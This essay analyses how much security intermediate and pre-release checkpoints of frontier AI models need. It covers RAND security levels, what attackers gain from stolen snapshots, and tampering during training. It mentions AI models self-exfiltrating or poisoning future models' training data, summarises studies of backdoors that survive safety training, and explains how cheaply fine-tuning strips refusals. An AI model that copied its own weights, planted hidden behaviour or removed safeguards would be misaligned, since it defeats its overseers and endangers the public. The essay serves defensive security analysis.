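# How much protection intermediate and pre-release checkpoints of frontier AI models warrant

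## What a checkpoint is and what there is to protect

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model's weights at one moment of training. The weights are the numbers the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it. A company training a frontier model, one that at least matches the most capable models of its day, saves many checkpoints and releases very few. Some can barely produce a sentence, and some are finished models that will help with nearly anything a user asks. People who work on AI security disagree about how strongly a developer should guard its checkpoints.

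An intermediate checkpoint is one saved before the training run ends. A pre-release checkpoint is any checkpoint of a model that the public cannot yet use, including a finished model that a company runs only for its own staff.

### From the first training step to release

Training a hypothetical model with one trillion weights begins by setting those weights to random numbers. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of text and other data, and developers save pretraining snapshots along the way. The last snapshot is the base model. It has most of the finished model's general knowledge, but it continues a user's text when the user would want an answer, so it may respond to a question about baking bread with five more questions about bread.

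Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program and training reinforces the attempts that a grader scored well. Reinforcement learning produces its own series of snapshots. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they often keep a version without that training, known as a helpful-only model. Testers need this version because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on a test of dangerous biology however much it knows.

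Near the end of development, testers compare several almost-final versions, called release candidates, and one of these becomes the released model. Real projects don't follow a simple sequence. Post-training experiments can start from an early snapshot while pretraining continues, a helpful-only version can branch off at several points, and staff may work with a candidate for weeks before customers see it.

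Developers save checkpoints during training mainly because hardware fails. Thousands of chips work in step, and one broken machine can halt them all. *BitSnap* (2025), a paper on compressing checkpoints, puts the rate at two machine crashes a day for Meta's model OPT and eight a day for its later Llama 3.1. After a crash, the run restarts from its last save and loses all progress since then. With eight crashes a day and one save an hour, it would lose half an hour per crash on average, or four hours a day. Saving every ten minutes would cut the loss to forty minutes a day, but each save also takes time, so teams typically save once every few hundred training steps.

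Developers also save checkpoints for evaluation and branching. Testers use them to see whether the model is still improving, and researchers use them to try several continuations from the same starting point. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's training software, describes runs that branch from a saved checkpoint to compare settings. Developers can delete most crash-recovery saves as soon as a newer one exists, but they keep copies for evaluation and branching longer, and more people need to open them.

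### What the files hold and how large they are

A file used only to run the model needs to contain little besides the weights. A trillion weights at 2 bytes each take up 2 terabytes (TB).

Resuming training takes more, because the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, has a memory of its own. At each step it computes a gradient *g* for every weight, a measure of how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error. Most large runs use an optimizer called Adam or a close relative, which keeps two running averages per weight:

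*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

Here β₁ and β₂ are fixed numbers slightly below 1. Adam then moves the weight by an amount roughly proportional to *m*/√*v*, so a weight moves steadily if its gradients keep the same sign and hardly moves if they fluctuate. The averages *m* and *v* are the optimizer state. Nobody can compute them from the weights alone, and *LLMTailor* (2026), another paper on checkpoint storage, warns that a run resumed without them can have large spikes or noisy updates.

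The run also keeps a more precise 4-byte master copy of each weight, because many updates are too small to register in a 2-byte number. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, counts 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the working copy, 4 for the master copy and 4 for each of the two averages. For the trillion-weight model, that is 14 TB, seven times the size of the weights alone.

The Allen Institute's software leaves out the 2-byte copy and rebuilds it from the master copy on loading, reducing the total to 12 bytes per weight, or 12 TB for a trillion weights. Tao and colleagues found that a real checkpoint of a model with 166.7 billion weights occupied 1,863 GiB (about 2.0 TB), within 0.04 GiB of the size predicted at 12 bytes per weight. That difference covered everything else in the file: the step counter, the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator,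 the run's configuration and a manifest of the data.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, counts the large size of frontier models as a help to defenders, because it makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. But a thief who only wants to run the model has no use for the optimizer state, so a defender watching for large transfers should look for 2 TB, even where the stored file is 14 TB. The configuration and the manifest are also sensitive, because they record part of how the developer trained the model. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, treats such know-how as something to protect in its own right, and as harder to isolate than a file of weights, because it also exists in source code, conversations and people's heads.

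### Five levels of security

RAND's 2024 report also introduced the scale that most discussions of weight security now use. The report draws on interviews with some thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights and gives estimates, made with the experts, of how feasible each is for five classes of attacker. Each security level (SL) describes the protection a system needs against one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

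| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Individual professional hackers, capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
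| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed widely about the top two levels. Their views ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop everybody to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

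Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, appear to be no higher than the middle of the scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews placed both companies at or just below SL3. A second account of the same story, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), places them below SL3. Anthropic disputes the assessments and says that RAND made them without access to its internal systems. But Faisal also notes that Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 put nation-state attackers with novel methods outside the scope of its current protections. Requiring SL4 for a half-trained model would therefore demand more protection than these companies seem to provide for their finished ones.

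RAND's scale also covers unreleased models. RAND names five environments in which weights need protection, and three of them can hold a model before release: training, the research environment and internal deployment. RAND also warns that securing one copy thoroughly achieves little if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. Checkpoints increase the number of copies, and not all of them are in data centres. The speaker in *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, though this is becoming less common.

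The scale does not include a rule for matching models to levels. RAND states explicitly that the levels connect security measures to likely results but do not specify which results a given model requires.

### Theft, tampering and misuse

RAND's report deals with theft, including copying and imitation of the weights. Theft is close to irreversible. Once attackers have the weights, they need only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which RAND thinks they might infer from the weights.

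Tampering means altering the weights, or the data and code that shape them, so that the model later behaves in a way its developer did not intend. RAND treats this harm as outside its scope, but it matters a good deal for intermediate checkpoints. Unlike a change to a released model, a change to a pretraining snapshot can carry over into the base model and every version that descends from it, though later training may erase it. This risk depends little on the snapshot's own abilities, so an early checkpoint too weak to be worth stealing may still be worth protecting against alteration.

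The tamperer could also be an AI model. Anthropic's August report lists ways one of its own models might cause a catastrophe, including poisoning the training data of future models and "self-exfiltration", in which the model copies its own weights out of the company. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the list in his commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

People with legitimate access can misuse a model without stealing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that came to light in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was among the company's most capable and was available to them for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic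 closed the route the day it learned of it. Stronger security for the weight files would not have prevented this misuse, because the contractors took no weights and instead went beyond the access they had been given to the platform.

That case depends on the distinction between security and safeguards. Security keeps the weights from being stolen or altered, while safeguards are measures against harmful use or behaviour. Some safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, run on the developer's servers, so they don't constrain someone who steals the weights. Trained refusals are part of the weights and remain after a theft, though an attacker who can retrain the model may be able to remove them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 show that little of this protection has to be in the weights, since the two have identical weights but Fable 5 has broader filters.

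Anthropic's risk reports list "security controls and deployment safeguards" as separate kinds of protection, but in practice they overlap. RAND's SL3, for instance, includes monitoring and blocking malicious queries, because an attacker can learn a good deal about a model by questioning it. The distinction still matters for checkpoints because many of them have no deployment safeguards. A base model has had no refusal training, a helpful-only model lacks it by design, and neither has filters unless someone has added them. Protection for such a checkpoint therefore depends almost entirely on security.

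### The dispute over unfinished models

Some argue that an unfinished model needs less protection because it can do less. Security should be proportionate to risk, which depends largely on capability, and capability grows over a training run. Protection also slows researchers' daily access to the files they work on. In their view, it makes little sense to guard a snapshot from the first week of pretraining as heavily as the finished model.

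The other side answers that a pre-release model lacks safeguards and may be more capable than anything its developer has released, so it needs at least as much protection and perhaps more. For example, Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported on an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's top model, Mythos. Mowshowitz notes that a general index of capability put Model 2 only about a month of progress ahead. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 for Mythos 5. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, concludes that protections must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors".

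However, Model 2 was in use inside the company and was not a half-trained snapshot. It shows that an unreleased model can be ahead of the released ones, but not how early in a run that can happen. The two sides largely have different files in mind. Few people would defend light protection for the helpful-only version of a finished frontier model, or demand SL4 against theft for a snapshot that cannot yet hold a conversation. They mainly disagree about the copies in between: late pretraining snapshots, base models and early reinforcement-learning snapshots. The first side's argument has a gap here, because a checkpoint is usually weaker than the model it will become but can still be stronger than the models an attacker can already get. If a run is meant to produce a model well beyond the last release, its checkpoints may surpass that release long before the run ends.

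RAND's report is compatible with both positions. RAND expected that developers might match security measures to each model's assessed risk, or apply them by default to potentially risky models that nobody had yet assessed. Most intermediate checkpoints have not been assessed, so a developer who wants to guard them lightly needs at least a rough estimate of what they can do.

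## What an attacker gains from an unfinished model

A thief who copies a half-trained model gets less than the finished product, but the shortfall is not proportional to the amount of training left. Pretraining brings its largest improvements early, while some skills appear only in the last few per cent of the run or in post-training. The thief's gain also depends on computing resources, because a thief without a large cluster to finish the training has to use the snapshot more or less as it is.

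### How quickly pretraining improves a model

Developers track pretraining by the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −ln *p*. The overall loss is the average over a large body of text.

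In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a formula to their final losses. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team trained according to its findings:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. A and B set the scale of the two penalties, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink.

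"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) models loss as E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. It gives the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With a tenth of the data, only the last term changes, rising to 0.311, and the loss is 2.08. With half the data, the loss is 1.97. The last nine tenths of the data therefore lower the loss by only 0.15, and the second half accounts for less than 0.04 of that.

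Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a published chart and found that the formula with these constants fitted them poorly. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded the constants too coarsely. Their estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, with a wide margin of error on B.

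| Share of the 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.08 | 2.07 |
| 50 per cent | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| 100 per cent | 1.94 | 1.97 |

With either set of constants, most of the drop in loss that remains after the first tenth of training has happened by the halfway point. This example is only an illustration, because a frontier model of 2026 has a different architecture and different data and would need its own constants. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) does describe the Chinchilla fitting method as still widely used.

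A snapshot at 10 per cent is not nearly as good as the finished model, even though their losses in the table are close. Loss is an average over every token, including the many easy ones that even a weak model gets right, and small differences per token multiply over a long text. With a gap of 0.15, the finished model gives the correct text of a typical 100-token passage about 3.3 million times the probability that the early one does. Small differences also multiply in tasks with many steps. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes a twenty-step task about 36 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes it about 82 per cent of the time.

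*How2Everything* (2026), a study of how well models write practical instructions, found this gap between loss and skill in real snapshots. For OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, the researchers compared a snapshot from 5 per cent of the way through pretraining with the completed base model. Their losses on the text of correct instructions differed by only about 0.03, but the completed model scored at least four times as high at writing such instructions. Across nine snapshots of this model, the rankings by loss and by skill were only weakly correlated (0.23). The correlation was 0.92 for a much smaller model in the same family, with one billion weights.

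### Why a snapshot scores below its potential

The scaling law describes finished runs. A snapshot taken mid-run usually does worse than the law would predict for the same amount of data, because the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is still high. Developers raise the rate at the start, keep it high for much of the run and lower it towards the end.

*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) explains the effect by comparing training to travel along a river valley. A high learning rate moves the model quickly along the valley but also makes it bounce between the steep walls. Lowering the rate reduces the bouncing and lets the model settle towards the valley floor. A mid-run snapshot is already well along the valley but still partway up one of the walls.

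Many training runs use a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate follows a smooth curve down to a planned end. The planned end affects the rate at every step, so a halfway snapshot of a long run differs from the final model of a run planned to be half as long. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that snapshots from cosine runs understate what a model could have achieved with the tokens it had seen. It also found that keeping the rate constant for most of the run, then lowering it in a short "cooldown" over the last 10 to 20 per cent of steps, matched the cosine schedule. In a longer run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown of 10,000 steps, or 5 per cent, came very close.

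A thief can apply a cooldown to a stolen snapshot. For a snapshot from halfway through a constant-rate run, a cooldown that makes up 10 to 20 per cent of the total steps takes about 6 to 12 per cent of the compute for the full run. A 5 per cent cooldown takes less than 3 per cent. In the Chinchilla example, the 20 per cent cooldown would produce a model with a loss of about 1.96, against 1.94 for the finished one. For a snapshot at 10 per cent of the run, a cooldown of 10 to 20 per cent takes only 1 to 2.5 per cent of the full compute, but the resulting model has still trained on little data.

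An attacker can also get part of the benefit of a cooldown without any extra training, by averaging the weights of successive snapshots. The same 2024 study found that this improved the model, though not by as much as a cooldown. Developers use the method too. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes merging the last three checkpoints of a training stage to make the final base model. Several neighbouring snapshots can therefore be worth more than any one of them, even to a thief who can't train the model further.

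The evidence on cooldowns comes mostly from small models. The 2024 study's fullest test on ordinary benchmarks used a model with one billion weights, and only some of the model's scores jumped during the cooldown. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports that a disproportionate share of the fall in loss comes in the last 10 to 20 per cent of training. Nobody seems to know exactly what changes inside the model. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) looked for improvements in the model's internal features and reached no useful conclusion. Still, the evidence points clearly enough to improvement that a developer who tests a raw snapshot should expect a capable thief to get better performance from it than the test measured.

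### Measurements on public checkpoints

Frontier companies don't publish their intermediate checkpoints, so the best evidence about them comes from open projects. EleutherAI released snapshots of its Pythia models in 2023 for research on partly trained models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) did the same with Olmo Hybrid, which it released in March 2026. *How2Everything* tested snapshots of two of its predecessors, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. Each snapshot wrote step-by-step instructions for practical goals, such as maintaining a turnstile or cooking a stew, and another model judged whether they contained a mistake serious enough to make them fail. The scores below are percentages for the versions with 32 billion weights.

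| Stage of training | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of pretraining | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| 5 per cent | 6.0 | 13.3 |
| 10 per cent | 9.3 | 17.1 |
| 20 per cent | 8.9 | 21.5 |
| 40 per cent | 9.4 | 22.3 |
| 60 per cent | 12.5 | 25.2 |
| 80 per cent | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| 100 per cent | 15.0 | 32.3 |
| After midtraining | 32.3 | 35.2 |
| After post-training | 40.1 | 42.5 |

After a tenth of pretraining, Olmo 3 already had more than half the score it would reach at the end of pretraining, and 40 per cent of its final score. OLMo 2's score barely moved between 10 and 40 per cent of pretraining. By the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 had reached only 37 per cent of its final score, compared with 76 per cent for Olmo 3. A rule such as "protect everything after the halfway mark" would therefore cover very different levels of skill in two models of the same size from the same developer.

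Much of that difference arose in midtraining, a short stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers train the model on carefully chosen data. Olmo 3's midtraining data included mathematics, code and examples of written-out reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues ran the stage twice for the larger model, each time on 100 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the 5.5 trillion used in pretraining. The model's combined mathematics score rose from 48.4 to 66.8 in one run and 65.4 in the other, and merging the two resulting models gave 69.7. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose much less, from 71.7 to about 76.

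A thief who takes a snapshot just before midtraining gets most of the model's knowledge but misses much of its skill at mathematics and code. Lowering the learning rate in further training would not recover all of that skill, because the gain also depends on the midtraining data. Some midtraining data is public, however. Ai2 has published its collection, and a thief could use it to train a snapshot stolen from another developer, though nobody has measured how well this works for a frontier model.

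A developer can't use these figures to judge how dangerous its own snapshots are. Olmo 3 is far from the frontier. On a closely related version of the same score, it reached 43 after post-training, while GPT-5, a 2025 model, reached 68. A model's ability to write instructions for a stew is also a poor guide to its skill at cyberattacks or biology. The figures are more useful as a warning against assuming that ability grows in proportion to the percentage of training completed.

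### What post-training adds, and what it costs

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company also described R1-Zero, an experimental version made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, without first training it on examples of good answers. DeepSeek reported that during this training, R1-Zero's first-attempt success rate rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students.

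*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that the improvement took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of the compute used for pretraining. That would cost about $200,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assume for a similar chip. A thief who had stolen the base model and knew the method could have made the same improvement for that amount, without paying for pretraining.

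Reinforcement learning has since taken a larger share of training compute. The same paper notes that OpenAI increased its compute for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between two of its reasoning models, o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. If R1-Zero's 3.75 per cent rose tenfold and pretraining stayed the same, reinforcement learning would use more than a third as much compute as pretraining. The base model would then have received less than three quarters of the whole run's compute. Leading developers publish few exact figures, so this is a guess at the scale and not a measurement of any 2026 model.

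Olmo 3 gives a more detailed account, though of a much smaller project. Base training of the larger model took about 47 days and post-training about 9. Ettinger and colleagues then continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, about 12 per cent of the GPU time used for pretraining. The model's score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 on AIME 2025 and from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, while its general knowledge hardly changed.

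Olmo 3 gained most of its reasoning ability before reinforcement learning, however. Its developers first trained the base model on about 2.25 million example answers, many with reasoning written by other open models, and after this imitation stage alone it scored 66.2 on AIME 2025. Ai2 has published these examples, so a thief with a good base model could train on the same kind of data and would need reinforcement learning mainly to improve on the result. The size of that improvement would depend on the thief's skill as well as on compute, because *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that performance levels off at different heights for different methods.

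Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new ability or brings out what the base model already has. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both positions. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens existing ability. They compared models by the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, and found that with a large enough *k* the base model matched or outperformed its trained successor. Yuan and colleagues argued the opposite that year, with evidence that reinforcement learning combines skills from pretraining into new ones.

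Shen and colleagues tested the question with chess, where a program can check every move. They trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion weights on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, though it could also reinforce wrong ones. The chance of succeeding on the first attempt improved throughout, but for the larger models the chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen attempts stayed nearly flat. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore seems to depend on how hard the task is for the model, and results from chess may not hold for language.

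A stolen base model is more worrying if reinforcement learning only sharpens skills the model already has, because a thief may be able to make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. If a base model solves a problem in 2 per cent of its attempts, for example, a user who tries 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. When success is easy to recognise, as with a program that either runs or doesn't, the base model may be nearly as useful as the finished one, though slower and more expensive to run. When recognising a right answer takes an expert or a laboratory, the roughly 98 wrong ones are a serious obstacle. Repetition won't help at all with skills that the finished model has but the base model never displays.

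Shen and colleagues also found that models with longer pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. The pattern held for a one-billion-parameter language model that they trained on mathematical text. If it also holds for frontier models, a thief who steals an early checkpoint cannot fully make up for the missing pretraining by spending more on post-training.

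### The attacker's sum

An attacker who intends to finish the model can estimate the gain from stealing a snapshot as follows:

gain = value of the finished model − cost of the remaining training − loss from delay

The delay matters because a model is worth less once rivals have caught up. As a hypothetical example with invented numbers, suppose a full run, including post-training, costs 100 units and takes 100 days. The finished model is worth 200 units to the attacker, and each day of delay reduces that value by half a unit.

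The first attacker has ample compute and can continue the run as fast and as well as its developer could. A snapshot at 10 per cent leaves 90 units of training and 90 days of delay, so the attacker gains 200 − 90 − 45 = 65 units. The gain is 125 units at 50 per cent and 185 at 90 per cent. But this attacker could also have trained a model from scratch and gained 200 − 100 − 50 = 50 units. The theft therefore adds only 15 units at 10 per cent, 75 at 50 per cent and 135 at 90 per cent.

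The calculation changes for an attacker with little compute. Suppose its cluster is a twentieth the size of the developer's, so that finishing even the last tenth of the run would take 200 days. It instead gives the stolen snapshot a light round of post-training, which costs 1 unit and takes 20 days. The first term is then the value of the improved snapshot. Suppose this is 40 units for a snapshot taken 50 per cent of the way through the run and 120 at 90 per cent, but nothing at 10 per cent, because better models are available for free. Subtracting 1 unit for training and 10 for delay leaves gains of 29 and 109 units for the two later snapshots. The attacker could not have trained such a model alone, so the whole gain comes from the theft.

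| Snapshot | Gain from theft, ample compute | Gain from theft, little compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 15 | 0 |
| 50 per cent | 75 | 29 |
| 90 per cent | 135 | 109 |

Different assumptions would change the totals, but the difference in pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. For an attacker with ample compute, the gain rises steadily from the first day, because the attacker can skip whatever training is already done. An attacker with little compute gains nothing until the snapshot, after improvements that need little compute, is better than any model available for download. After that, the gain can rise quickly. If a run aims far beyond the best downloadable models, this point could come early, and the zero in the table would be wrong.

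A cooldown also helps the small attacker less than the earlier percentages suggest. A 5 per cent cooldown from the halfway snapshot takes 2.6 units of compute, or about 53 days on the small cluster. Including the delay, the attacker gives up nearly 29 units, so the cooldown is worthwhile only if it adds at least that much to the model's value. A snapshot at 90 per cent may not need the full cooldown, because the developer may already have started lowering the learning rate.

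The first column probably overstates the value of an early snapshot to an attacker who wants to finish training it, because it assumes the attacker can train as well as the developer. An attacker with inferior data and methods would have to use them for the remaining 90 per cent of the run, and would end up with a worse model than the developer's. However, the cost of training from scratch leaves out research, and this understates the snapshot's value, because even an early snapshot reflects some of the choices that came from earlier experiments. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, but this excluded earlier experiments, and RAND cites an estimate that the company's total spending on hardware was well over $500 million.

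Another reason to doubt that anyone would steal a very early snapshot is that an attacker with access to the developer's systems at 10 per cent of the run could wait 90 days and take the finished model. In the example, waiting is worth 200 − 45 = 155 units, against 65 for stealing the snapshot and finishing it, because the developer pays for the training. Early theft makes sense mainly for attackers who take whatever they find or who expect to lose their access, as a departing employee or an intruder who expects to be discovered might.

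### What optimizer state and a series of checkpoints add

A full checkpoint also contains the optimizer state, the running averages that allow training to resume smoothly. Developers use it when they move from one training stage to the next. In *ArchSpace* (2026), for example, each later-stage run starts by restoring the weights and optimizer state of a chosen pretraining checkpoint.

The optimizer state is useful to a thief but not essential. Old gradients fade from its averages, so someone who continues training without them can rebuild them. With a β of 0.999, an average depends mostly on the last thousand steps. Olmo 3's larger model took about 656,000 steps to pretrain, so a thousand steps would be less than 0.2 per cent of such a run. *Towards Guided Descent* reports that a β of 0.9999 can help during a cooldown, but even that extends the period only to about ten thousand steps, or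 1.5 per cent. A thief without the optimizer state would have to restart training gently to avoid unstable updates, but could still finish the model if they had the means to do so.

A series of checkpoints can reveal more than the final one alone. An attacker can compare successive checkpoints to see how fast the weights were changing at each point, which gives some indication of the learning rate, and test them to see when particular skills appeared. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model's mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 while its training data grew by less than 2 per cent. Anyone with the checkpoints from before and after that rise would know that the developer had changed the data at that point, and roughly what the new data was for, but would not have the data or know which parts of it mattered.

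*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which RAND published in July 2026, covers this kind of knowledge. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems materially better or more efficient, including methods for pretraining, post-training and running finished models. Drawing on twenty experts, the report identifies 44 ways in which these insights might leak. It proposes five insight security levels, which add measures to the existing security levels for model weights.

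RAND's distinction between stolen weights and stolen insights helps in assessing what a thief gains from a checkpoint. A thief can use stolen weights at once, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains from then on. But a thief without the compute, data and engineers to apply an insight can do little with it except sell it. RAND estimates that such insights have historically increased what a given amount of compute can achieve roughly threefold a year. A competitor a year behind in its methods could therefore gain more from learning how a model was made than from the model itself.

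A series of checkpoints contains both model weights and some of the developer's insights into training. RAND notes that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. It also allows a developer to choose a high security level for its weights and a lower one for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. With a series of early checkpoints, attackers may be more likely to target the insights, because each checkpoint is too weak to be worth much but together they record how the developer trains its models. RAND's main principle for protecting insights is compartmentalisation, which means limiting how many people and systems have all the information. Under this principle, a researcher who needs one checkpoint would get access only to that one.

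### Tampering during training

The calculation of an attacker's gain omits attackers who want to alter a model. They can leave the remaining training to the developer, so their gain depends on whether the change survives that training.

Later training alters a model only where its behaviour on the training examples can improve. Further training will therefore tend to correct a change that makes the model worse at ordinary tasks, but a change that affects only situations that rarely or never occur in training may persist. The amount of training left also matters, because a change made 10 per cent of the way through pretraining has to survive the rest of that stage as well as post-training, while a change to the base model has to survive only post-training.

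Two experiments from 2024 suggest that later training does not reliably remove planted behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave normally unless a certain cue appeared in the prompt. The hidden behaviour could survive several standard kinds of safety training, and it was most persistent in the largest models. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues corrupted 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion weights. Three of the four kinds of bad behaviour they tried to plant were still measurable after post-training.

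Hubinger and colleagues made their change late, and Zhang and colleagues spread theirs through the data. Neither experiment altered a stored checkpoint partway through pretraining and then continued the run, so it is uncertain how well a single change to an early checkpoint would survive trillions of further tokens. A late change seems more likely to survive than an early one, but a developer shouldn't count on an early one disappearing.

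The case for keeping a snapshot secret grows with what the snapshot can do, but the case for protecting its integrity, the assurance that nobody has altered it, depends on what the final model will be able to do. For a frontier run, that is a reason to protect integrity from the first day. A run that crashes several times a day reloads its weights from storage after each crash, and each reload is an opportunity for an altered file to enter the run.

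Protecting a checkpoint's integrity can be much easier than protecting its secrecy. A developer can compute a short fingerprint of each checkpoint when saving it, store the fingerprint where anyone able to modify the stored checkpoints cannot change it, and check the file against it before loading. This hardly slows research because it doesn't restrict who may read the checkpoint. It does not detect corrupted training data or code, because a checkpoint made with them will still match its fingerprint. To deal with that kind of corruption, a developer needs trusted copies from before it began, which is a reason to keep a few old snapshots that would otherwise be too weak to be worth storing.

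## How much the missing safeguards matter

People who want strict protection for pre-release models often cite the models' lack of safeguards. This is a weak argument about theft, because a thief can remove nearly all of a released model's safeguards anyway. It is a much stronger argument about people who already have access to the model, and about what the model may do without being asked.

### What a thief can undo

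Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so someone who steals the weights faces only the safeguards trained into the model, mainly refusals.

Most of the evidence on how long safeguards last comes from research on open-weight models. Anyone who downloads such a model is in the same position as a thief, because both have a private copy that nobody monitors. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to build safeguards that could survive under these conditions, and reports that further training could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen. By comparison, pretraining a large model takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

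The usual explanation is that safety training changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of models, describes the argument that such training often adds only a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. Even harmless further training can weaken safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, by training the protected models on ordinary text unrelated to biology. The protection quickly became ineffective, so a thief who adapted a stolen model to some harmless purpose might weaken its safeguards without meaning to.

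Undoing safeguards is also cheap. The longest training runs that O'Brien and colleagues used against their own models took about 10,000 steps, on models with 6.9 billion weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50. The cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the same run on a model with a trillion weights would cost about $7,200, and 300 steps would cost about $220. These figures are rough, because spreading a very large model over many chips raises the cost, while many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which lowers it. Either way, the cost is small for anyone who can afford to run the model.

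Researchers have had limited success so far in making safeguards more durable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which calls this work promising but difficult to do robustly, and notes that training on as few as ten examples has broken some of the best methods. Methods are also hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, points out that earlier papers each chose their own attacks and measures. Developers rarely publish tampering tests of their own models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it for harmful purposes as a test before release.

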